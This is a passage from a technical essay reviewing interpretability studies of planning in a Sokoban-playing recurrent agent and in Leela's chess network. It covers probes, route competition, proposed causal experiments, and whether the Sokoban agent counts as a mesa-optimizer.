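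The examples do count against some simpler explanations. They show that the network can form plans when there aren't exactly four boxes, and that it doesn't have to build them outward from the agent's position. Bush and colleagues drew the levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, and they show five examples of each kind without a success rate, so we don't know how reliably the network forms such plans.

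They also report that on some boards without an agent, the network forms a plan but many steps later represents none, although the boxes and targets are still in view. They don't explain why, but a visible target is evidently not enough for the network to keep representing a route.

### The evidence against the four tests

The target marks pass the timing test too easily, because the network can compute them from the picture before it completes any route. They look the same on all four targets, so they don't show whether the network decides early which target a particular box will go to.

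There is indirect evidence that the code for a target square stays the same when the route to it changes. If the code did change, future moves should have added much more than six points to the regression for entity channels. But that regression is linear and averages over very different channels, so it could miss a dependence on the route in one of them. Neither group reports comparing the entity channels before and after a box is diverted onto another route.

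Bush and colleagues' levels in which a wall appears and blocks a route give some evidence about how the network repairs a plan. In at least four of their five printed examples, the new route leads to the same target as the old one. But this would also happen if the target square just kept starting plan segments that run backward from it, and the levels did not make another target more attractive once the wall appeared.

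These results fit an anchored target better than they fit a network that has only routes and a fixed evaluation. The network marks target squares, and these marks follow the board far more than the plan and feed into the signals that end a route. However, no test has successfully written a mark into the network.

### Writing in a false target

The missing experiment, which no one appears to have published for either Sokoban agent, would put a false target into the entity channels while keeping the picture the same. Bush and colleagues' interventions changed parts of routes, and those in *Interpreting learned search* changed pushes, next actions and the connections between path channels. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say their research objective is to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its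 "true goal" is. They claim in their conclusion to have identified plans, a transition model and "sort of a value function", but they do not list a representation of the goal.

The nearest attempt is in the earlier probing study of the same agent, where Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict the next target and used it to edit the hidden state. The agent's action changed to match the edit in 4.6% of cases on average and in 13.2% on a more lenient best-case count, far below the figures for box directions.

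This failure is hard to interpret. The probe was not very accurate (an F1 of 0.54), so its vector may not match anything the network uses. Taufeeque and colleagues also edited only one square at a time, and they suggest that the activations elsewhere still held contradictory information. All four targets also need a box eventually, so changing which one comes next could change the order in which they are filled without changing any route.

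To run the missing experiment, a researcher would pick an empty floor square that a box can reach. In all three layers, they would set the entity channels at that square to the values those channels normally have on a target, and erase those values at one of the real targets. They would have to correct for each channel's displacement. They would also have to repeat the edit at every tick, because the encoder sends the picture to every layer at every tick and would otherwise restore the original marks. They would leave the path channels unedited and watch what happened in them.

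If new segments grew backward from the false target and a box ended up there, the stored marks would be anchors for the routes. If routes merely stopped at the false target when they happened to cross it, the marks would act only as stop signals, which is their clearest role in the known circuit. If the routes did not change at all, the encoder's direct connections to the path channels might be determining the routes. A second experiment could test this by altering only those connections' response to the target and leaving the entity channels intact. Altering both at once would be much less informative, since it would be close to showing the network a different board.

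The researcher should count a box's first arrival at the false target as a success, even if the box doesn't stay there. The picture shows the box on ordinary floor, so L2H7 would presumably keep marking it as unsolved and the agent might push it away again. The researcher should also compare the success rate with the rate for equally large random edits.

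## Does the Sokoban agent represent which box goes to which target?

The marks on the target squares do not show which box will go to which target, but the agent solves a level only if its four boxes end on four different targets. The agent could store a target for each box, or it could extend routes from all the boxes and targets at once, with the routes interfering with one another until no two end on the same square.

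### Two boxes sent to the same target

Bush and colleagues show five handmade levels in which the decoded plan at first sends two boxes to the same target and later sends one of them elsewhere. The level they discuss most fully has one box in the upper left, another in the lower left, a target at the far left and other targets near the top right. The upper-left box can reach only the far-left target, so the level is lost if the lower-left box goes there instead.

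For the first three ticks, the arrows decoded from the second layer lead both boxes to the far-left target. Over the fourth and fifth ticks, the lower-left box's arrows change to lead to a target at the top right, while the upper-left box's route stays the same. The agent has made only one move by then, so a change on the board is unlikely to have prompted the new route.

Another of the five levels has the same structure. The lowest box can reach only the lower-right target, and a second box that was also heading there switches targets at the fourth tick. In a third level, the box that switches targets joins a route to the top-left target that the network had already built.

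Bush and colleagues infer that the agent predicts and evaluates the consequences of its pushes, and that it has learned that a target can hold only one box. In a 2024 probing study of the FAR.AI agent, Taufeeque and colleagues found one channel that identifies solved targets with an F1 of 93%. But the picture shows which targets are full at the moment, and in the worked level the far-left target is still empty when the plan changes. If Bush and colleagues are right, something in the network must treat a target as taken because a route leads there, and the examples don't show what that is.

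Competition between routes could produce the same change without any stored assignment. Suppose that routes grow backward from every target, including those at the top right, and that one of them reaches the lower-left box a few ticks late because it has further to go. That box then has two possible first pushes, which inhibit each other, and it switches when the later one wins. The upper-left box keeps its first push because no second route reaches it. In this account, the network never represents that the upper-left box has only one option.

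This explanation has a gap. The route that connects first usually wins in the FAR.AI agent, so something must weaken the lower-left box's original route. A signal at the far-left target that weakened both arriving routes equally would be enough. The lower-left box would then switch to its alternative, and the upper-left box's route would recover once the competing route was gone. Nobody appears to have identified such a signal, so the competition account is as incomplete as the one it would replace.

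Another experiment by Bush and colleagues shows that a conflict at a single target square can change how the agent moves a box. They built 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box straight onto its target, it seals the corridor. Without extra time to compute, the agent makes this mistake and solves none of the levels. At the target in the corridor mouth, the researchers then added the probe's vector for the agent stepping onto that square. When made in the second layer, this edit often led the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. The edit concerned where the agent would walk, not which box belongs on which target.

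The FAR.AI agent sometimes fails to resolve conflicts over a target. Taufeeque and colleagues show a medium-difficulty level in which it pushes one box onto a target, pushes it off again, puts a second box there, and repeats this indefinitely. Each swap incurs a penalty for the extra steps and gains nothing. They compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a 1973 problem on which planners fail if they pursue subgoals one at a time, because achieving one undoes another.

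An agent that stores a stable assignment of boxes to targets should leave one of the boxes where it is. In this level, the agent either has no such assignment or keeps changing it. But Taufeeque and colleagues say that such failures are rare and that the network usually handles dependencies between boxes, so the level is weak evidence about how the agent normally plays.

### Walls that appear and disappear

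In the levels where Bush and colleagues added a wall, the decoded plan changes over the next few steps. In one level, the plan first took the central box straight down to the central target, and the new route goes left, down and then right to the same target. In another, the new route goes right, down, left and up. The network can evidently change a route mid-episode, sometimes to a much longer one.

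The return to the same target is less informative, because the target stays in view and the network can keep extending routes from it. Also, if three boxes already have routes to three targets, the fourth box can only go to the fourth target, whether or not the network stores an assignment.

A researcher could reduce this problem by replacing the target with plain floor in the picture when the wall appears. The network could then find a new route to the hidden square only by using something in its memory. What it uses could still be the last part of the old route, so the researcher would need to erase that too.

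Bush and colleagues also tried the reverse and removed a wall, which opened a shorter route. The agent's plan changed in three of their five examples:

| Wall removed after | Box's planned route | Shorter route now available | Did the plan change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | up, right, down | right | Yes |
| Step 1 | around a wall | down | Yes |
| Step 2 | left, up, right | right, up | Yes |
| Step 2 | up and around a wall | a shorter route through the gap | No |
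| Step 3 | right, up, left, down | left, up | No |

They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones. The timing loosely fits this, since the plan changed in both levels where the wall disappeared after the first step, but not in the level where it disappeared latest. But five handmade levels are too few to establish a pattern.

An added wall blocks the old route, while a removed wall leaves it usable. An agent that stored only its targets and recomputed its routes at each step should find the shorter route in all five levels. The two failures therefore suggest that the route persists from step to step. They are also consistent with a network that stores both a target and a route, because such a network could also keep an old route that still works.

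The FAR.AI agent can also abandon a usable route. Taufeeque and colleagues used their box-direction probe to steer it along one for the first four steps of a nearly empty level. When they stopped steering, the agent switched to a shorter route. An imposed route may be easier to displace than one the network built, so the two results need not conflict.

In all five levels with a removed wall, the better route leads to the same target as the old one. So these levels test whether the agent improves its routes, but give it no reason to change which box goes to which target.

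### What the researchers probed for

Bush and colleagues chose properties of single squares, on the grounds that what happens to a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours. Besides the direction of the next push off a square, they probed for:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square;
- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and whether it will push a box off it again, ignoring direction;
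- the direction in which the agent will next leave the square, and the direction from which a box will next arrive there;
- the agent's future actions, predicted from the whole of a layer's state.

The versions without directions were only slightly easier to decode, which suggests that the network represents the directions. None of these properties specifies the square where a particular box will end up. The direction from which a box will arrive comes closest, because at an empty target it is the direction of the last push in some box's route. But it doesn't identify the box, since either of two boxes could arrive from the left.

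A reader also can't always recover the assignment by following the arrows, because the push probe predicts only the *next* push off each square. Suppose one box will cross a square going right and another will later cross it going down. Until the first box has passed, the probe should output "right" there, so a reader who traces the second box's route will follow it to the first box's target. The decoded plan would then appear to send both boxes to one target even if the network represented their routes separately. This probably doesn't explain the worked level above, where the two routes separated within five ticks, but it could contribute to examples that span six steps, in which boxes may already have moved.

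The network could still represent the assignment at single squares, by representing the location of a box's target at the square where the box stands, much as it represents the direction of the next push. The focus on single squares therefore does not explain why the list leaves out a box's final square.

Taufeeque and colleagues came closer to answering this in 2024 by training probes for both the next box and the next target. The causal columns below give the share of interventions that changed the agent's action as the edit implied. The lenient count treats an intervention as successful if at least one of three alternative edits works.

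| What the probe predicts | Score | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will next leave each square | F1 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will next leave each square | F1 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Square of the box the agent will move next | F1 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Square of the target the agent will fill next | F1 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
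| The agent's next move | F1 85.0% for left, 92.2% for right | – | – |
| Whether the agent is walking in a cycle | F1 31.0% | – | – |
| Output of the value head | 97.7–99.7% of variance, from the whole board | – | – |

A probe for possible box directions reached an accuracy of only about 30%. For the value head, probes that used one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2% of the variance.

The probes for the next box and the next target concern the order of play. Even together, they do not show which box goes to which target, because the agent may move one box out of the way and then put a different box on the next target. A network could also represent a complete assignment without having selected which target to fill first.

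The score for the next target is less impressive than it looks. Imagine a crude probe that marks every empty target as the next one. At each step, it marks the correct square along with all the other empty targets. If *k* is the average number of empty targets per step, its F1 on the marked squares is

F1 = 2 / (1 + *k*).

This gives 50% with an average of three empty targets and 54% with 2.7, about the same as the trained probe. Taufeeque and colleagues do not report the average, but between two and three is plausible for hard levels, where placing the first boxes takes many steps. The trained probe may therefore detect little more than which targets are empty, which is already visible in the picture.

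The probe for the next box does better than this. A similar crude probe that marked every unplaced box would reach 74% only if an average of 1.7 boxes were still unplaced. But many of these predictions are easy, because the agent often pushes the same box several times in a row and stands beside it.

To test for causal effects, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations *h* as little as possible while raising the probe's score to a chosen level *α*. With *p* for the probe's weights, the edited activations are

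*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, *α* − *h* · *p*) / ‖*p*‖².

They then checked the agent's action, so an edit that changed where a box would end up but not the next move could count as a failure. The low figures for the next box and the next target show that these edits rarely control the next move, but don't measure whether an edit can change which box goes to which target.

The later work on path channels doesn't fill this gap. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account of the circuit as partial. None of their channel groups pairs boxes with targets, although any of the 21 unlabelled channels might help to do so. The mechanisms they describe for building and selecting routes don't by themselves explain how the agent chooses which box to push next, or when it switches boxes. The long-term channels can hold a later push for a second box, but they represent the timing of that push without identifying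 the box.

### A probe for a box's final square

A direct test would be to use the activations at a box's current square to predict where the box will end up, in levels where the first part of its route doesn't depend on which target it is going to. For example, a box could start at the left end of a corridor that opens at the right end onto two targets, one above and one below, with room for the agent to get behind the box on either side. The first four pushes are to the right for both targets.

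A second box, far from the corridor, determines which target the first box has to take. In half of the levels, walls let the second box reach only the upper target, so the first has to take the lower one. In the other half, this is reversed. The researcher would label each level with the target where the agent puts the first box and drop the levels the agent fails. With equal numbers of each outcome, a probe that guesses would be right half the time.

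The linear probe would take only the activations at the first box's square as input. The same probe on the raw board should do no better than guessing, since that square looks the same in every level. But the network also sends every square a pooled summary of the whole board, and the probe might use it to detect the walls around the second box. The levels should therefore include several reasons for the first box to go up or down, such as a third box that could also go to one of the targets, or a detour that makes one target take more moves to reach. The researcher would train the probe on some of these reasons and test it on the others. If it still worked, it would be detecting something the different situations share, and the obvious candidate would be the box's destination.

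The path channels need a separate check because, although they would all indicate a push to the right at the box's square, they might do so more strongly when the route later turns up than when it turns down. In the FAR.AI agent, the researcher could train one probe on the path channels alone and another on the remaining channels. Flipping each level top to bottom would balance any built-in bias toward up or down.

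The agent would have to stand still for several steps while the researcher ran the destination probe and a probe for the pushes beyond the corridor at every tick. If the destination became decodable before the turn at the end of the corridor was settled, that would be evidence that the network stores the target separately from the route. If it became decodable only afterwards, the information could have travelled back along the finished route. If the destination probe never beat guessing, even once the route was complete, the network would probably have no simple code for the destination at the box's square, and only the chain of pushes would link the box to its target.

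Ordinary levels have targets in many different places, so they need a more general probe. Let *g*_b be the activations at a box's square and *g*_t those at a target's square. A matrix *W* can then give every pair a score,

*s*(b, t) = *g*_b · *W* *g*_t,

and the probe predicts the target with the highest score for each box. With 32 activations per square, *W* has 1,024 entries. Boxes often go to the nearest target that they can reach, so the researcher should score the probe on the cases where this simple guess is wrong.

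If the corridor probe succeeded, the researcher could use it to intervene in levels where both boxes can reach both targets. Suppose the agent plans to send the first box up and the second box down. The researcher would add the vector for "down" at the first box's square and leave all the planned pushes alone. If the network keeps one assignment for all its boxes, the first box's route should turn down and the second box's route should turn up, even though the researcher didn't edit the second box's activations. The second box's route might also change because the two routes now collide at the lower target. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher would check whether the second box's code changes before the first box's new route reaches that target.

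## What makes one Sokoban route win over another?

When a box can reach a target by two routes, the network must choose one, even if it has already stored where the box should end up. The FAR.AI agent chooses square by square, among the directions in which a box could leave each square, rather than comparing whole routes. The rest of a route affects the choice at a square only by strengthening or weakening an activation there.

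### Competition between directions

Two routes from the same box usually start with different pushes, so the box's square is active in two path channels at once, for example "down" and "right". The kernels between these channels have negative weights, so each activation reduces the other. Each channel also has a positive connection to itself, which helps sustain its activation. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

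By the end of training, the average weight is about 0.5 within a direction and about −0.2 between directions. In a rough calculation, these weights turn a small lead into a win within four rounds. Suppose "down" starts at 0.50 and "right" at 0.45, and nothing else affects them. In each round, a direction keeps half its value and loses a fifth of the other's. After one round the values are 0.16 and 0.125, after two they are 0.055 and 0.031, and after three they are 0.021 and 0.004. In the fourth round "right" becomes negative. Both values shrink only because the calculation leaves out the support that each direction gets from the board and from neighbouring squares on its route.

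Taufeeque and colleagues tested the mechanism on a level with two equally good routes, one of which normally suppresses the other. When they set the kernels between "down" and "right" to zero, both routes stayed active. This test covers a single level, but the four networks they trained from other starting points have largely the same pattern of weights. Only the short-term channels compete this way, so the competition doesn't disturb later pushes in the long-term channels.

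Taufeeque and colleagues also traced when the competition appears in training, using the index

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|),

where "self" is the average weight within a direction and "cross" the average weight between directions. The index rises from −1 to +1 by 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. But it equals +1 as soon as the first weight is positive and the second negative, however small they are. The sharp rise therefore marks the point at which the signs became right. The weights themselves went on growing long afterwards.

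### How obstacles remove a route

If routes only competed, the network could get stuck with a strong route that leads to a dead end. Taufeeque and colleagues use a 20×20 level to show how it avoids this. A route grows backward from the target and reaches a junction, where it can continue upward or turn left. Routes tend to go straight when they can, so this one continues upward, hits a wall, turns, and hits another.

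The second wall produces a strong negative activation in the path channel. The kernels that extend a route pass on whatever value they receive, so they now carry this negative value back along it. The upward branch weakens at the junction and stops suppressing the left branch, which then grows until it meets the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the negative values near the second wall positive, the first route survived and the network tried to complete it through the wall.

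Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this test on 512 levels. They looked for moments when the activation on a planned square fell by more than half in one step, just after the activation on a neighbouring square had become negative. They replaced the neighbour's value with its absolute value and counted a success if the planned square no longer lost activation. This worked in 85.1% of cases (95% confidence interval ±5.0 points) in the long-term channels and 48.9% (±3.3 points) in the short-term channels. They attribute the lower figure to other sources of negative activation in the short-term channels, which also comes from competition between directions and from heuristics that keep boxes from getting stuck.

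These percentages probably overstate the effect of the negative signal, because the intervention replaced the neighbour's negative value with an equally large positive one, which the extension kernels would pass to the planned square as support. Setting the neighbour to zero would isolate the effect of removing the negative signal. The researchers also selected cases in which a neighbour was already negative, so the percentages don't measure what share of all abandoned routes disappear this way.

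Removal also depends on a balance with extension. On a 40×40 version of the same level, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.4. The plan then entered a loop, and the network could not back out of it.

A wall in the box's path is also fairly easy to detect. Bush and colleagues show five handmade levels in which their agent first plans a short route and then replaces it with a longer one, in some cases to the same target. In at least three of these levels, the short route would fail because the agent could not reach the square it would have to push from. In one, the first push would seal a corridor with the box, and the agent could not get round to the side it would have to push from next. The decoded plan switches to a longer route within the first six ticks.

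To make this switch, the network would have to detect that the agent cannot reach a certain square and weaken the box's route as a result. Negative activation from a wall in the box's path would not explain the switch. Taufeeque and colleagues mention heuristics that may do something similar in the FAR.AI agent, but they do not describe how the heuristics work.

### A long route that beats a short one

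The network can choose a longer route over a shorter one, even though the reward falls by 0.1 for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network penalizes length, using a level where a box can reach a target by a route of 13 squares on the left or 7 squares on the right. They wrote both routes into the hidden state at the start, stopping each two squares short of the target, and let the network continue. Both routes reached the target, and the longer one won because it arrived with a higher activation. When they instead stopped the long route three squares short and the short route two, the short route won.

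The first result is more informative because, if each square counted substantially against a route, the short route should have won when both had equally far to go. The second result is compatible with such a penalty, because the short route was also closer to completion. The experiment used only one level, with the long route always on the left. Testing a mirror image of the level would help show whether the network simply favours some directions, as it slightly favours "down" over "right" in the level with two equal routes.

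Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent's preference for short routes comes from how it builds them. A convolution extends a route one square at a time, so a short route usually connects first, and its stronger activation then suppresses the alternatives. If a route of *L* squares grows from each end at *r* squares per tick, it connects after about *L*/(2*r*) ticks. Without the prefilled squares, the 13-square route would therefore take nearly twice as long to connect as the 7-square one.

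The network probably also favours routes with few turns, because turns are harder to extend than straight lines. These routes tend to earn more reward, since the agent needs at least two extra steps to walk round a box before pushing it in a new direction. Both preferences would let the network choose routes with few steps without calculating how many steps each route takes.

A network that built routes in this way would tend to choose short ones even without a step penalty, so it is difficult to know how much the penalty contributed. Training an agent of the same design without the penalty would show whether it still chooses short routes.

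### Forcing the agent onto the longer route

Bush and colleagues changed the outcome of this competition without changing the board, diverting their agent's path in one set of levels and a box's route in another. They added the vector for "never" along the short route at every step, and added the direction vector at the start of the long route only until the agent had taken it. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

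| Intervention | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% (±32.7) | 29.8% (±36.8) | 27.8% (±37.9) |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% (±13.9) | 30.9% (±25.8) | 4.1% (±5.4) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations across five sets of random vectors. The standard deviation for the trained probes is at most 2.4 points. Each set of 200 levels consists of 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections, so it is less varied than its size suggests.

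The random vectors' success rates varied widely. In the third layer, the five rates had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one was above two-thirds. So some random vectors diverted the agent's path in most levels, while others hardly ever did. Each level has only two routes, so any disturbance that reliably weakens the short one may lead the agent to take the other. This explanation fits the results for box routes in the third layer least well.

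To change a box's route, the researchers wrote in only the first push of the long route. When the intervention succeeded, the network supplied the remaining pushes to the target. So the representation of planned pushes affects which route the agent takes, and the network can complete a different route after a local change. The vector for "never" may also act somewhat like the negative activation at a wall, although Bush and colleagues studied the other agent and did not trace the mechanism.

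The box still ended on a target, but this is weaker evidence about how the network represents the box's destination. The other three boxes stood next to the other three targets, which left one natural target for the fourth. That target also stayed in view, as in the levels with added walls, so the network could keep extending routes from it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level, so the box ended on a target in every success by definition. The failures may include cases in which the box ended up somewhere useless, as well as cases in which the agent took the short route.

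As in the repair test, the levels would be more informative with a second free target and a fifth box that could fill whichever target the fourth box left empty. Suppressing the short route to the first target would then give the agent a choice between a long route to that target and a shorter route to the second.

### Can an activation be both a route and its value?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations in the path channels work like a learned value function, by which they mean whatever scores routes during planning, not the value head. The activations resemble such a function in some respects. A stronger activation beats a weaker one, and a problem at the far end of a route eventually lowers the activation of its first push, much as a conventional search program's evaluation of a distant position changes the score of the first move that leads there.

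To see where the criterion would be in this arrangement, it helps to write out how an activation changes. If we leave out the gates and treat the three layers as one, the activation *a* for direction *d* at square *x* changes at each tick roughly as follows:

*a*_d(*x*) ← *s* · *a*_d(*x*) + *E*_d(*x*) − *c* · Σ *a*_d′(*x*) + *B*_d(*x*), summed over the other directions *d*′.

Here *s* is the strength of a direction's connection to itself, and *c* is how strongly the directions inhibit each other. *E* is the input from neighbouring squares through the extension kernels, and *B* is the network's contribution from the board. *B* is positive beside boxes and targets, and negative at obstacles and where a route should end.

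None of these terms represents the criterion by itself. The filters behind *B* start routes at targets and stop them there, which makes the goal of putting boxes on targets implicit in those filters. The preference for short routes is implicit in the kernels behind *E*. These filters and kernels are fixed weights, and most of them also help to build the routes. In the notation of successor features, each activation combines what will happen (*ψ*) with how much it is worth (*w*). A researcher therefore cannot lower a route's value without removing the route, because both depend on the same activation.

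The activations also match the training reward only loosely. At ordinary distances, the two-path experiment supports Taufeeque and colleagues' claim that the activations do not capture the length of a plan at all. The claim is slightly too strong, because on very large boards the activations fade as a route grows. The 10-point bonus for finishing a level depends on all four boxes, but Taufeeque and colleagues find that the network handles each box separately. None of the mechanisms they describe would give a route a higher activation because it leaves the other three boxes solvable, although the unexplained heuristics might.

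The tests establish that activation falls when a route is blocked and that stronger routes suppress weaker ones. The activation could measure whether a route is feasible and how soon it will connect, rather than how much reward it will bring. These are difficult to separate in Sokoban because a feasible route to a target is usually worth taking. The known mechanisms also don't fully explain the choice of route. Taufeeque and colleagues report that slightly changing an obstacle's shape, or moving the agent by one square, sometimes changes the chosen plan in a way that does not correspond to the best solution.

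The network may estimate route length elsewhere. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the value head probably counts the active squares in the path channels, but they do not report a test of this. The idea is plausible because more planned squares usually mean more steps and a lower remaining reward. A researcher could test it by activating extra squares in the path channels, away from any box, and checking whether the value estimate falls by a consistent amount for each. But the value head doesn't affect the agent's moves during play, so even if the count were confirmed, it wouldn't explain why a short route wins.

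### Is the network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present their agent as a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimizer because it searches for good weights. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, that network is called a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective.

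Good results alone don't make a system an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because its designer optimized it for that, but doesn't itself search for ways to do so.

Unlike a bottle cap, the FAR.AI agent represents more than one route for the same box, suppresses one of them, and can abandon a route that leads to a wall and develop another. Taufeeque and colleagues call it an agentic mesa-optimizer, in contrast to transformers that other researchers had described as mesa-optimizers because they internally fit a linear regression. The word "agentic" is reasonable because the network plans actions and then carries them out.

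It is much less clear whether the agent has an explicitly represented objective, and the answer depends on what counts as explicit. In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues define search or optimization as considering many plans and picking the best one according to some evaluation criteria. The agent comes close to meeting this definition, which, unlike Hubinger and colleagues' definition, does not require the criteria to be explicitly represented.

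The evidence that the Sokoban network learned to search is considerably stronger than the evidence that it has an explicit objective. Many of the weights that determine which route wins also build the routes, and no one has shown that the preference can change while route-building still works. An objective fixed in the weights could arguably still count as explicit, since a conventional chess program's evaluation function also stays the same from game to game, and nobody would deny that the program is an optimizer. But a programmer can usually replace the chess program's evaluation function and keep its search procedure.

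FAR.AI's earlier work on mazes shows how little a network may need to do to be called a learned optimizer. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network trained on 9×9 mazes and then run on a 33×33 maze. The network appears to mark dead ends as negative and the two endpoints as positive, and to spread these values until only the path between the endpoints remains. The post calls this "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two endpoints, but adds that its range of goals is very limited. These mazes also have only one path between any two points, so the network eliminates squares and never has to rank one solution above another. The Sokoban agent is a better example of a learned optimizer because it chooses between routes that would both work, but its known mechanisms are similarly limited to connecting boxes with targets.

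Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the one an observer would infer from what the system does. Someone watching the Sokoban agent on ordinary levels might infer that it tries to minimize steps. The two-path experiment suggests that internally it favours the route that connects first or most strongly, which is usually also the shortest. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the differences between the learned value function and the training reward as benign, and here the main consequence is a few extra steps.

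Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is enough to guarantee one. To show that the Sokoban agent has an objective of its own, researchers could look for a small change to the weights that makes it push boxes to a different kind of square without changing how it extends routes, avoids walls and resolves conflicts. Neither group has reported such a change.

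## Chess: future moves are decoded, but is an aim?

The board doesn't show a coming checkmate or win of a piece, so a chess network would have to construct any target found in its activations.

Chess papers call the square a piece moves to its "target square", but this square is part of the route. The term can therefore wrongly suggest that researchers have already found a representation of an aim. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The target square of the last move is h4, but White's aim is the king, which stands on another square. The target square matches the aim only when a move captures the piece that the player wanted to win.

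These papers also count each player's turn as one move. The third move is therefore the player's own second move, and a "mate in two" takes three moves.

### What the network computes about the third move

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that a network could hardly solve by rules of thumb. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning line. They dropped the puzzles that a much smaller network could solve and those that Leela's policy network could not, which left about 22,500. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, often because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects are generally weaker in puzzles without this pattern, so the evidence mostly concerns sharp, sacrificial play.

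For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that spoiled the winning first move but hardly affected the smaller network's choice. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. Copying the activation at the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They excluded the altered square and the first move's destination, which obviously matter. Of the other 61 squares, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

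This information reaches the first move through attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between squares. One head, L12H12, often carries it from the destination of the third move to that of the first. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting only the weight for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero.

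Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When the third move was a rook move, for example, Jenner and colleagues blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. Such interventions lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, so the network seems to compute what a piece would do after it arrived. But the experiment covered only puzzles whose winning line continues after the third move, which excludes those where the third move is checkmate.

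Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that takes the first move's destination and scores each of the other squares as a possible destination of the third move. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

The probe shows that the network represents the third move, which is part of the route, but the copying experiment could have affected more than the route. The activations at h4 might represent that a rook will come there, that a rook there gives mate, or that the line is a good one. All three are false in the altered position, so copying activations from that position could remove any of them. The size of the effect doesn't show which of them the network was using.

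### Longer lines and competing lines

Diogo Cruz extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found that the fifth move's destination affects the first move in most kinds of puzzle, and that the seventh move's destination has a small effect. Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, although copying activations at those squares had little direct effect.

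The probes became less accurate for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move they did only slightly better than probes on an untrained network. If the network first chose a final position and then filled in the moves leading to it, the last move might be among the easiest to decode. The results look more like the network extends a line of moves forward from the current position. This is only weak evidence against a separate target, because the network could represent an aim such as "trap the king" without yet representing the move that completes it.

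Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz looked for puzzles in which the network favored two first moves about equally, each with a clear continuation, and found about 600 among 4 million. Weakening the later part of one line, by copying altered activations into the destination square of its third move, often raised the odds of the other line's first move, much as blocking one route in the FAR.AI Sokoban agent lets another replace it.

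A network with only routes and a fixed evaluation would behave like this, and so would one that represented two possible targets and compared them, because both would have to plan through the squares the experiment disturbed.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

A later study is more informative about the evaluation because it concerns positions where the network seems to find the right move and then plays another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read a choice of move from every layer of Leela's network by switching off the contributions of all later layers and passing what remained to the policy head. In many puzzles, the correct first move was the top choice at some middle layer but not at the end. They call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

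In 87% of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 77% the correct first move gives check. In 68%, the network ends up playing a quiet move instead. Nearly 4,000 of the forgotten lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

To see whether the look-ahead had failed on these puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues. They found that the look-ahead was largely intact. The third move's destination still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could decode that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for the solved puzzles.

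It is less certain that look-ahead produced all of the forgotten solutions. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which the third move's destination mattered and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. When they cut the one connection in L12H12 from the third move to the first, the correct move no longer ranked first in 30% of the puzzles. Cutting all the other connections in that head had this effect in 10%. Cutting both the original connection and the corresponding one in a second head raised the figure to 44%. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since the information can take other paths. But the earlier layers also tend to rank aggressive moves highly, and such moves are usually correct in these puzzles, so some solutions may have ranked first for that reason.

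The layer-by-layer readings can also be used for the timing test, which is whether an end appears before the route to it. In one mate in two that the network solves, Black sacrifices a knight on g3 and then mates with a rook on h6. The knight move first becomes the favourite at layer 6, but a queen check overtakes it at layers 9 and 10. At layer 12, the favourite is to move the rook to h6 immediately, with a probability of 52%. The final layer returns to the knight move with 88%. The layer 12 result doesn't establish that the network represents the mating square before the order of moves, because the knight move was already the favourite several layers earlier, and the immediate rook move may be favoured simply because it puts pressure on the king.

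### Changing the preference without changing the line

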